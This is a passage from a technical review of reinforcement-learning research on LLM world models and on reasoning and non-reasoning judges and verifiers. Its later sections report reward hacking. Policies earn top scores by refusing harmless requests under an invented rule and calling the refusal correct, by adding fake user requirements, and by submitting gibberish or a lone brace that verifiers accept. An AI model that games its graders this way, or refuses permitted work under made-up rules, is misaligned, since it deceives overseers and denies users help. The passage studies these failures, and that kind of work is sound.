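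The model often reconsidered as it reasoned. In 129 chains of thought from four of the domains, the team counted 1,347 places where it interrupted itself with "Wait!", an average of 10.4 per prediction. One software-engineering prediction contained 56. The chains came from selected demonstrations, though, and the count doesn't show how often reconsidering corrected a mistake rather than introducing one.

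One example is more informative than the count. The agent enters the command `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`, which requests data from a web server on the same machine and passes it to a program that formats it. The usual result is a neat block of data. In this session, the model worked out that something else would happen:

1. Node.js, which the server needs, is not installed.
2. The server therefore never started.
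3. Nothing is listening on port 3000.
4. The request fails, and the `-s` option hides the error message.
5. The formatting program receives empty input.
6. It stops with a particular error, a `JSONDecodeError`.

The correct reply is a short error message. A model that answered directly would have to infer that message from the missing software without writing down the intermediate steps, and it would be biased towards the most common continuation of such a command, which is wrong here.

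### Reinforcement learning for better predictions

A reward for accurate predictions can greatly improve a model that reasons, but the average score may exaggerate how much the model has learned about actions. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of 31 text games that describes each state as a structured list of objects and properties. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and then applied GRPO. A prediction was correct only if it matched the whole next state, the game's score and whether the game had ended.

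| Model | State stays the same | State changes | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.98% | 0.08% | 7.11% |
| After fine-tuning | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| After GRPO, reward of 1 or 0 | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| After GRPO, reward tailored to the task | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

Judging from the overall figures, the state stayed the same in about 59% of the test steps. Multiplying each gain by its share of the steps shows that these unchanged states account for 26 of the 30 points that the better version of GRPO added. A program that simply copied the current state, and got the score and the ending right, would reach 59% without modelling any action. The trained model's 63% is only about four points higher, and GPT-4 remained far better on the steps where the action changed the state. To prevent this kind of copying,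 the Qwen Team removed steps without a visible change from its Android, web and desktop training data.

Wu and colleagues saw clearer gains on web pages, where the model had to predict only what changed. GRPO raised its F1 score from 49.94% to 65.11%. An agent that used these predictions to choose between actions then completed 14.29% of its tasks instead of 12.06%. These results compare ways of training a reasoning model, so they don't isolate what the reasoning contributed.

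RWML comes closer to a test of reasoning because one of its baselines predicts without reasoning first. The method trains the agent itself to predict the replies to its actions, on the theory that this should help it choose better actions. The agent reasoned before predicting each reply and learned from rewards using GRPO. The baseline learned from the same data by supervised fine-tuning, with an empty reasoning block before each reply. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports how often each agent then succeeded on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and customer-service tasks (τ²-Bench).

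| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Direct prediction, fine-tuning | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Prediction after reasoning, GRPO | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task success only, GRPO | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Direct prediction, then task success | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Prediction after reasoning, then task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The gap between the second and third rows is large, but the two methods differ in more than reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the exact wording of a reply, and here it also damaged the model's other abilities. On a test of general knowledge, the household agent's score fell from 77.3% to 67.2% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 74.9% after RWML. The researchers doubt that the missing reasoning explains the whole difference, since the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model. Training a direct-answer version with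 GRPO would have isolated the effect of reasoning.

The benefit also seems to require training. The prompt asks for reasoning, so the untrained models probably reasoned too, but more than four in five of their predictions were wrong. Accuracy on the embedding measure rose from 16.8% before RWML to 76.2% after it for the household agent, and from 18.9% to 73.8% for the customer-service agent. Human annotators, who accepted a prediction only if it contained everything the agent needed for its next decision, found that accuracy rose from 11% to 67% and from 13% to 61%.

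The Qwen Team found a similar effect on agents. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on single predictions, with no practice at using tools, and its score on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.25% to 39.55%. The predictions it made in its reasoning about an environment's reply were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. The original model predicted that changing the routing table would fix this, and tried variations until time ran out. The trained model predicted that the server would check its list of known recipients before the routing table, so it changed the list, and the tests passed.

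### How far direct prediction can go

In well-defined environments, a small model can predict the next observation almost perfectly without writing any reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to output the next observation directly, using 40,000 trajectories for each of three text games, 70,000 for WebShop and 160,000 single tool calls from StableToolBench. The table compares this model with two much larger models that received three worked examples in the prompt. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real observation exactly.

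| Environment | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 67.13% | 77.04% | 99.87% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 49.44% | 73.08% | 98.60% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 44.27% | 49.12% | 70.60% |
| WebShop | 65.90% | 56.65% | 79.05% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.90% |

Exact match puts the two large models at a disadvantage because they had little chance to learn each environment's phrasing. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does limit how much reasoning could add. A model that is already right 99.87% of the time can improve by at most 0.13 percentage points.

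RWML's agent, which reasoned, reached only 76.2% on ALFWorld by a more lenient measure. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues' model had more information. It received a full description of the household at the start, which can include what is inside closed drawers, while RWML's agent had to guess what it would find. Li and colleagues also trained their model on more than twice as many trajectories as RWML's entire training set had single steps. The table fits this explanation, since Li and colleagues' model received a full starting description only for ALFWorld and SciWorld and did much worse in the other environments.

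Small errors could still accumulate over a long simulation. To check this, Li and colleagues let seven agents work inside the simulated environments and then repeated the same actions in the real ones. On ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as the agents did when they worked in the real environment from the start. The figure was 91% for SciWorld, 92% for TextWorld and 67% for WebShop.

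The WebShop figure is low, but higher than the single-step accuracy would suggest. If 79% of single predictions match exactly and errors are independent, a run of five steps is free of errors only 31% of the time ($0.79^5$). Many of the errors must therefore have been harmless, such as a wrongly predicted product in the search results that the agent would never have chosen. Harmless errors may also partly explain why SWE-World's agent gained so little from reasoning.

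### Following a program step by step

The rules of a text game usually need one small update per action: the agent opens the fridge, and the fridge is open. Running a program can take hundreds of updates before anything appears on the screen. Consider this loop:

```
x = 3
for i in range(1, 5):
    if x % 2 == 0:
        x = x // 2
    else:
        x = 3 * x + i
print(x)
```

It halves `x` when `x` is even, and otherwise triples it and adds `i`. Someone tracing it by hand would write down the value after each pass:

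| `i` | `x` before | Rule | `x` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | odd: 3 × 3 + 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | even: 10 ÷ 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | odd: 3 × 5 + 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | even: 18 ÷ 2 | 9 |

The program prints 9. Each row can be worked out from the row above it with one easy calculation. A model that answers directly has to produce the 9 immediately after reading the code, without first writing down 10, 5 and 18. It might recognise a similar loop from its training data, but if it has to guess, the code's appearance gives it no reason to prefer 9 to 7 or 12. A wrong answer also gets no credit for being plausible, whereas a predicted web page can.

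One wrong row in a trace usually spoils all the later ones. If a model gets each row right with probability $p$, it completes $n$ rows without an error with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per row, it would trace this loop correctly 96% of the time, but a loop of 100 passes 37% of the time. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per row would increase the figure for the longer loop to 90%. Reasoning should therefore help most with programs that are too long to predict without it but short enough to trace reliably.

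In an example within that range from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, an agent displays a short file and, several turns later, asks the terminal for its size in bytes. The model predicting the terminal's output lists the file's characters one by one in its chain of thought, including the invisible line breaks, and gets the exact answer, 53. If it answered directly, it would probably give a roughly correct number, which an agent that had not counted would find just as convincing.

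In another example, a Python program sets its random-number generator to a fixed starting value, 42, and prints the generator's output. That output is completely determined, but calculating it takes far more arithmetic than the model can write out. The model recognises this in its chain of thought and settles for a reply in the right format. It can still use relations between values that it can't compute. In another session, it gave two identical files the same SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, as a real system would.

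Developers can also train a model to produce the trace itself. Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* discusses as related work, learned to simulate execution one step at a time from recordings of code interpreters and Docker containers. Because the recordings contain the true intermediate values, there is no need to have a stronger model generate explanations afterwards, which is what SWE-World's and DreamGym's developers did.

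Yang and colleagues used predicted results of machine-learning experiments as rewards for research agents. Although these experiments also run code, no chain of thought could trace them, because training even a small model involves millions of numerical updates. The world model can only estimate the score from what it has learned about similar experiments and from visible features, such as a learning rate that is far too high. Reasoning can help it find a bug that would stop the program, a task close to judging a patch. Reasoning seems less likely to help distinguish a sound method that will score 0.81 from one that will score 0.83.

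### Facts that reasoning can't supply

Reasoning can combine facts in the model's input or memory, but it can't recover a fact that is in neither. In an ALFWorld example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, an agent looking for a knife considers going to a countertop it hasn't seen. The trained model reasons that countertops usually hold knives, spoons and forks, and predicts a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop has forks, a spoon, wine bottles and two butter knives, which ALFWorld doesn't count as knives. The reasoning is sensible, but in a simulation based on this prediction, the agent would find a knife that isn't on the real countertop.

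Search is the extreme case because the reply depends on what is on the web at that moment. This is the main reason every model in the Qwen Team's test did worst on search. Factuality was the smaller model's weakest dimension even after reinforcement learning raised its score from 2.03 to 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Developers can get around the problem in three ways, none of which depends on longer reasoning. The first is to put the missing facts into the input. DreamGym does this by retrieving similar past steps, and removing them lowered scores by 4.7 points on WebShop and 3.6 on WebArena. The Qwen Team gave its simulator instructions that describe the hidden state of the environment, such as the contents of a database and who has permission to read it. Before training in the simulator, the 35-billion-parameter agent scored 32.4% on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of tasks across 32 applications.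 It scored 31.5% after training without the instructions and 36.1% after training with them. On MCPMark, another set of tool-use tasks, the corresponding scores were 21.5%, 24.6% and 33.8%. The Qwen Team also used the instructions to have the simulator inject errors, so the hidden facts may not account for the whole gain.

The second is to stop training the model to predict details it can't infer. For customer-service records, RWML's model predicts that a reply will contain a customer number and a full name, but not the actual number or name. This prevents the model from memorising the database while still teaching the agent what kind of information each tool returns.

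The third is to invent a world in which the simulator's facts are true by definition. The Qwen Team generated 1,000 fictional settings, each with its own database. One was a 2029 smartphone market with real brands and invented phones. Because the answers existed only in the simulation, the agent couldn't rely on its memory and had to learn to search. An agent trained in these settings improved from 34.0% to 50.3% on WideSearch, which tests how well agents gather information from the real web. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6% in the part of training where the two can be compared.

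Reasoning was useful in this kind of simulation. The search simulator is given the answer the agent is looking for and must not reveal it too early. In its chains of thought, the simulator compares the agent's query with the answer and checks that the results it is about to write don't give the answer away. The input contains all the necessary facts, and the difficulty is in using them correctly.

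### Less variety than the real environment

Many environments can respond to the same action in several ways, and an agent should practise with all of these responses. Suppose that after receiving instructions for fixing a phone, 60% of customers say the instructions didn't work, 30% ask for clarification and 10% get angry. A good simulator would produce all three responses at about those rates.

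Whether a model learns these rates depends on how developers train it. Supervised training minimises $-\log p$ of the recorded replies, and the best possible result is a model whose probabilities equal the real ones. A reward for matching the recorded reply has a different optimum. If the real replies have probabilities $p_i$ and the model produces them with probabilities $q_i$, the expected reward is

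$$\sum_i p_i\, q_i$$

A model that predicts each reply at its true rate gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A model that always predicts that the instructions didn't work gets 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the second model, and an agent trained with it would never encounter an angry customer. The threshold in RWML's reward also tends to favour the most common reply, though it counts sufficiently similar replies as the same.

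The chain of thought can narrow the range of replies further. RWML's model lists several possible customer replies in its reasoning and then picks one, which preserves variety only if different chains end in different picks. If the model almost always picks the most likely reply, the agent will rarely see the others.

The loss is not inevitable. DreamGym's full simulator uses reasoning and had the best or nearly the best rating on every criterion, including diversity. This fits the calculation above, because its developers trained it with supervised learning rather than a matching reward, and it receives varied examples from its store of experience. However, GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, are coarse and can't show whether rare replies occur at the right rate.

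A developer who knows which rare events matter can also request them. The Qwen Team used instructions to make the simulator return occasional tool errors, split results over several pages and let some operations in a batch fail. This gives the agent practice with such events even when the model's own predictions cover a narrow range, but it works only for events that someone has thought of in advance.

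## Training a policy against a judge that reasons

Reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training can still learn to exploit the judge's remaining errors. Results from the two software-engineering systems described earlier conflict. SWE-World's training run collapsed with a judge that didn't reason, while SWE-RM improved its policy without reasoning. Results on chat, creative writing and mathematics are also mixed. In the most detailed of these experiments, policies trained against reasoning judges earned excellent scores from a much larger judge by deceiving it.

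### How a judge's errors reach the policy

Suppose a judge grades 100 attempts at a task, 30 of which succeed, and reasoning lowers its false-positive rate (the share of failures it passes) from 0.40 to 0.28 while its recall stays at 0.70.

| | False-positive rate 0.40 | False-positive rate 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Failures passed | 28 of 70 | 19.6 of 70 |
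| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Precision | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Mean reward of a success | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean reward of a failure | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Difference in mean reward | 0.30 | 0.42 |

GRPO learns from the difference in the last row, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference $J$ and shows that a good attempt's expected advantage exceeds a bad one's by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, this gap rises from 0.60 to 0.86, so each update pushes the policy toward good attempts over 40% more strongly. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 2.18.

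Rad and colleagues then derive how the share of bad attempts, $p$, changes over time at a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If $J$ is positive, bad attempts eventually disappear, and the judge's errors only slow this down. If $J$ is negative, bad attempts take over. The change at $J=0$ also appeared in an experiment that trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. By this account, a policy trained against either judge in the table would eventually learn the task perfectly, and the judge's reasoning would only make it learn faster.

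However, the calculation gives every failure the same chance of passing. Suppose that one of the 70 failures is of a kind that the judge always passes. This lowers the judge's accuracy on the test set by at most one point. But the failure's mean reward is 1, compared with 0.70 for a real success, so $J$ for this pair is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30. GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts" (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026), so it will favour this failure over the correct answer.

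A judge's test set may not contain the trick that a policy later learns for fooling the judge. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a policy moves further from the judge's training data as it learns, so the judge has to extrapolate.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this drift on school mathematics problems. The judges saw no reference answer and scored answers directly from the probabilities of Yes and No. When a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 27% to 86% within 150 steps. The judge went from accepting 57% of held-out answers to accepting 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the false-positive rate rose less, from 16% to 47%, but the policy's accuracy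 still didn't improve.

One answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted was right in every step except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge that wrote out the sum would probably have caught this. But Wang tested no reasoning judges, and a policy trained against one might have learned to make mistakes that a written check misses.

### A large judge and its smaller imitators

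*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without reasoning in full training runs on ordinary user requests with no single correct answer. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b served as the *gold judge*, whose scores the experiment treated as the truth. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of these scores became training data for smaller judges.

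The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning ones learned to output the gold judge's score immediately. The reasoning ones learned by distillation, imitating the gold judge's chain of thought as well as its score, and then went through GRPO with this reward:

$$r(s,\hat s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } \hat s \text{ is not a valid score}\\[4pt] \dfrac{81-(\hat s-s)^2}{81} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

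Here $s$ is the gold judge's score, $\hat s$ is the small judge's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error, $(9-0)^2$. Predicting 6 when the gold judge gave 8 gets a reward of 77/81, or about 0.95, so small errors lower the reward only slightly. This stage mainly improved formatting. The share of the judge's outputs that were malformed, for example because the model repeated itself without stopping, fell from 5–10% to under 1%.

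Liu and colleagues then used each judge as the only source of reward to train three policies, made from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge periodically scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

Policies hacked the non-reasoning judges of every size. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, but their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Developers often try to prevent reward hacking by penalizing a policy for moving too far from the original, but this didn't prevent it at any of the four penalty strengths tested.

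The gold judge's scores for policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak score than those trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but their scores also declined afterwards.

### What the policies had learned

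Liu and colleagues read the answers behind these high scores and found that the policy made from Llama refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text that presented the refusal as correct. All of the roughly 100 answers they inspected did this.

The gold judge's chain of thought in one published judgement shows how the deception worked. It repeated the invented rule as fact and concluded that the refusal was correct, and the judge gave the answer full marks. The judge's instructions already told it to mark down answers written to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, without success.

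The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, and compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on difficult technical requests. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests. It had learned to insert extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if they came from the user.

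So a high score from the gold judge didn't mean that the policy had become more useful. Both kinds of small judge ended up rewarding bad answers, but they differed in whether the gold judge accepted those answers too. This is expected from distillation, since a small judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge will probably have the same weaknesses. A small judge that has learned only the scores may have weaknesses that the gold judge doesn't share, in which case the gold judge can expose the hacking. The slow improvement before step 700 may have been more genuine, but there is no way to know without human ratings.

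### Agreement on a test set was a poor guide

The study's controls are its best evidence that test accuracy can mislead. The table gives each small judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column describes how the gold judge scored the policies.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Result for the policies |
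|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores only | 87.82 | Hacked the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores only | 89.72 | Hacked the judge |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Hacked the judge |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Hacked the judge |
| 4B, reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | High gold scores |
| 8B, reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | High gold scores |

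The rubrics were lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each request. They raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge to about that of the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but the policies trained against it still hacked it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge did with or without rubrics, yet the policies trained against it scored far better.

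Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. Two of the reasoning judges had almost identical agreement, 85.99 and 85.94, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's chain of thought led to high gold scores. The original Qwen3-4B, which reasoned but had not been trained as a judge, gave very limited improvements. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. This requirement limits how far the result applies, because a developer who wants a policy to satisfy people has no record of people's reasoning to distil.

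The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues distilled three 8-billion-parameter judges from the gold judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. Their chains of thought averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34. Policies trained against the low-effort judge hacked it most severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained against the high-effort judge.

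A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, with the policy training on 32 Nvidia A100 processors and the reasoning judge running on another 32. That is roughly 7,700 processor-hours, half of them for the judge. Judges that compared pairs of answers took about six times as long as judges that scored answers singly, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of attempts. Liu and colleagues therefore tested pairwise comparison only on a small scale. The policy again hacked the non-reasoning judge and earned high gold scores with the reasoning one.

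### The opposite result in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and mostly found the reverse. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that picked the better of two stories without reasoning. It was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of new pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with and without reasoning, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

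On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the non-reasoning judges at every size. Policies then wrote two stories for each prompt and learned to prefer the one their judge chose. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

With a judge and policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 961 when the judge didn't reason and 803 when it did. A lead of that size usually means winning about 71% of comparisons. The policy trained against the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained against an untrained reasoning judge was at 542. Partly trained reasoning judges also sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones, although the partly trained judges were less accurate on the test set.

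The two studies differ in many ways, including the task and how the policy was trained. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the reasoning judges learned through GRPO while the others learned by imitating verdicts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Much of the conflict could come from how each study's gold judge reaches its verdict. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasons, and the successful small judges had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that answers directly, and the more successful small judges had copied its answers. In both studies, reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone did worse. The best small judge may therefore be the one that reaches its verdict the same way as the judge that grades the result. If so, neither study shows training against which kind of judge would produce better work by human standards. Raychev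 and colleagues tried a second learned judge as the grader in a limited follow-up, but the results were inconclusive.

### Verifiers that have the correct answer

The policy should have less room to deceive a verifier that has a reference answer, because the verifier only needs to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes two such verifiers, which ByteDance's Seed team built to train its reasoning model. Seed-Verifier returns YES or NO according to written principles, while Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons before giving its verdict. The table gives their accuracy.

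| Verifier | Training examples | Difficult cases with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | Over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Over 99% | 99.3% |

The second column of figures corresponds to 79 errors in 456 cases without reasoning and 3 with it. The team chose these cases from those that Seed-Verifier couldn't handle consistently, which exaggerates the difference. For example, Seed-Verifier sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected equivalent answers in different forms, such as $2^{19}$ and 524,288. On the training examples, the two verifiers were about one point apart.

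The team also states that detailed reasoning makes reward hacking harder. It reports no training run comparing the two verifiers, so this is the developers' judgement.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, did compare verifiers in training and reached the opposite conclusion. They began with hand-written rules for matching mathematical answers, which rejected about 14% of correct answers. When they added a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to recheck the rejected answers, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

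They then fine-tuned this model to be a better verifier. On answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began earning rewards with a single punctuation mark or a long string of gibberish. Its rewards surged while its real accuracy fell sharply. Even the best checkpoint from before the collapse scored only 55.6.

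A verifier called xVerify, which gives its verdict without reasoning, didn't have this problem. Throughout training, the system that used it gave rewards within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly with wrong answers designed to fool them, including empty symbols, gibberish, and sentences asserting that the answer was correct. The table averages the success rates they report for six kinds of attack.

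| Verifier | Text before the verdict | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 3B | None | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | Long reasoning | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | Long reasoning | 18.4% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Reasoning | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | Long reasoning | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Short reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | Long reasoning | 2.3% |
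| Qwen2.5, 32B | Short reasoning | 4.2% |

There are two proposed explanations for xVerify's resistance. The first is that a verifier that reasons writes text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can influence that text. This is consistent with the gold judge repeating an invented rule in its chain of thought. The second is that training a model only to separate right from wrong answers puts more pressure on it to ignore irrelevant features than training it to produce explanations as well.

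The experiment doesn't separate the two, because xVerify differs from the other verifiers in both its training data and its output, and no version of it reasons. The rest of the table also suggests that longer reasoning isn't always a weakness, since attacks succeed more often when reasoning is longer at 7 billion parameters but less often at 32 billion. So ByteDance's claim could hold for large verifiers even though Huang and colleagues' small one failed.

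General-Verifier is another exception. It was vulnerable to the attacks, but policies trained with it did well. On a second mathematics dataset, one such policy scored 60.6, compared with 58.7 for a policy trained with the rules alone. The untuned DeepSeek model was also vulnerable to the attacks but held up during training.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

A weakness does no harm until the policy happens to produce an answer that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this idea to predict reward hacking before training starts. For each known trick, they multiplied the rate at which the untrained policy produces it, $\hat p$, by the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 attempts in each training step, the *exposure* is

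$$256 \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

which is the expected number of times per step that the policy earns a reward with that trick. Suppose the policy answers with a lone opening brace 4% of the time. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier accepts a brace on 63% of problems, which gives an exposure of 6.5. The untuned model accepts it on only 13%, which gives 1.3. In the main experiments, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

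This helps explain why policies hacked the more accurate verifier more often than the less accurate one. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against a fine-tuned verifier and an untuned one, using difficult problems. The fine-tuned verifier was right more often on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policies hacked it in all three runs and the untuned one in one run.

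Policies exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first trick they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in just 6 it was also the one the judge accepted most often. The judge's overall accuracy was a much worse predictor.

Policies rarely produce these tricks by themselves. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 examples among 174,760 answers from their untrained policy, so they taught it the tricks before reinforcement learning. In the main runs, examples of the 14 tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. In six later runs, they taught only two tricks, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and still correctly predicted which one the policy would exploit first in every run. All the runs used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps. Longer training gives a policy more chances to find a rare trick, which may be why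 the deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment spread only after hundreds of steps.

These results also show that omitting reasoning doesn't make a judge safe. xVerify accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger and newer model that ran with thinking off, accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of problems. It accepted almost none of the other tricks, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a test without the brace.

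Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where passes are rare and GRPO therefore gives each one a larger advantage. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges passed about 20% of attempts on hard problems, giving each pass an advantage of about 1.9, compared with about 64% and 0.7 on easy ones. A trick that works on a hard problem is often the only rewarded attempt in its group. Developers tend to train on hard tasks because the policy learns little from easy ones, but hard tasks are also where a judge's errors have the most influence.

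Blocking a trick after a policy has found it may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training in two runs with a rule that rejected the first trick the policy had exploited. The policy then exploited a different one, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

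## The cost in time and compute, and using reasoning selectively

Reasoning takes time and computing power that developers could use to run more attempts. The delay is worst in a world model, because the agent must wait for each simulated reply before acting again. Judges are easier to speed up. A judge can reason only about uncertain cases, or a model can work out the right answer once and a fast judge can compare every attempt with it. These savings shrink when new data differ from the data used to tune the system, or when the fast judge's confidence doesn't reliably indicate when it is wrong.

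### A simple cost model

Suppose that each call writes $k$ reasoning tokens at $t$ seconds per token. If an episode has $n$ calls, of which $n_{\text{seq}}$ must wait for one another, reasoning adds

$$\text{time} = n_{\text{seq}} \times k \times t, \qquad \text{tokens} = n \times k$$

A set of parallel calls counts once towards the time, but the tokens from every call count towards the token total. The table compares a world model that simulates 12 executions in one episode with a judge that gives three verdicts at the end. The speeds are illustrative.

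| | Simulated executions | Final verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 12, in sequence | 3, in parallel |
| Reasoning tokens per call | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total reasoning tokens | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Added time at 50 tokens per second | 240 seconds | 20 seconds |

The world model uses four times as many tokens as the judge but causes twelve times the delay. Given these differences, it is reasonable that SWE-World keeps reasoning in the judge and usually leaves it out of the world model.

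Running calls in parallel adds little time only while the hardware has spare capacity. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, timed a 32-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 processor as it solved competition mathematics problems. One solution took 273 seconds and four in parallel took 288, but 32 took 1,434. Three parallel verdicts on one attempt would therefore take little longer than a single verdict. A training run that judges hundreds of attempts at once fills the processors, and the time then depends on the total number of tokens. In the chat experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning judge occupied half of the 64 processors.

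Likewise, if the trainer runs many episodes at once, other episodes can use the processors during the 240 seconds that one agent waits, so the loss may be closer to the compute for the 12,000 tokens than to four minutes of idle hardware.

### Reading a long history

The cost model leaves out the time a model needs to process its input. A judge of agents may read tens of thousands of tokens and write one. Montgomery and colleagues give formulas for the arithmetic in each part of this work. If $N$ is the number of input and output tokens together, their terms for one layer of the model add up to roughly

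$$N(8d^2 + 4dm) + 2dN^2$$

where $d$ and $m$ are the widths of the layer's two main parts. The first term covers the processing of each token, and the second covers attention, in which each token draws on all the earlier ones. Only the total $N$ matters, so a token costs about as much arithmetic to read as to write. Adding 1,000 reasoning tokens to a 60,000-token trajectory raises the first term by 1.7% and the second by 3.4%.

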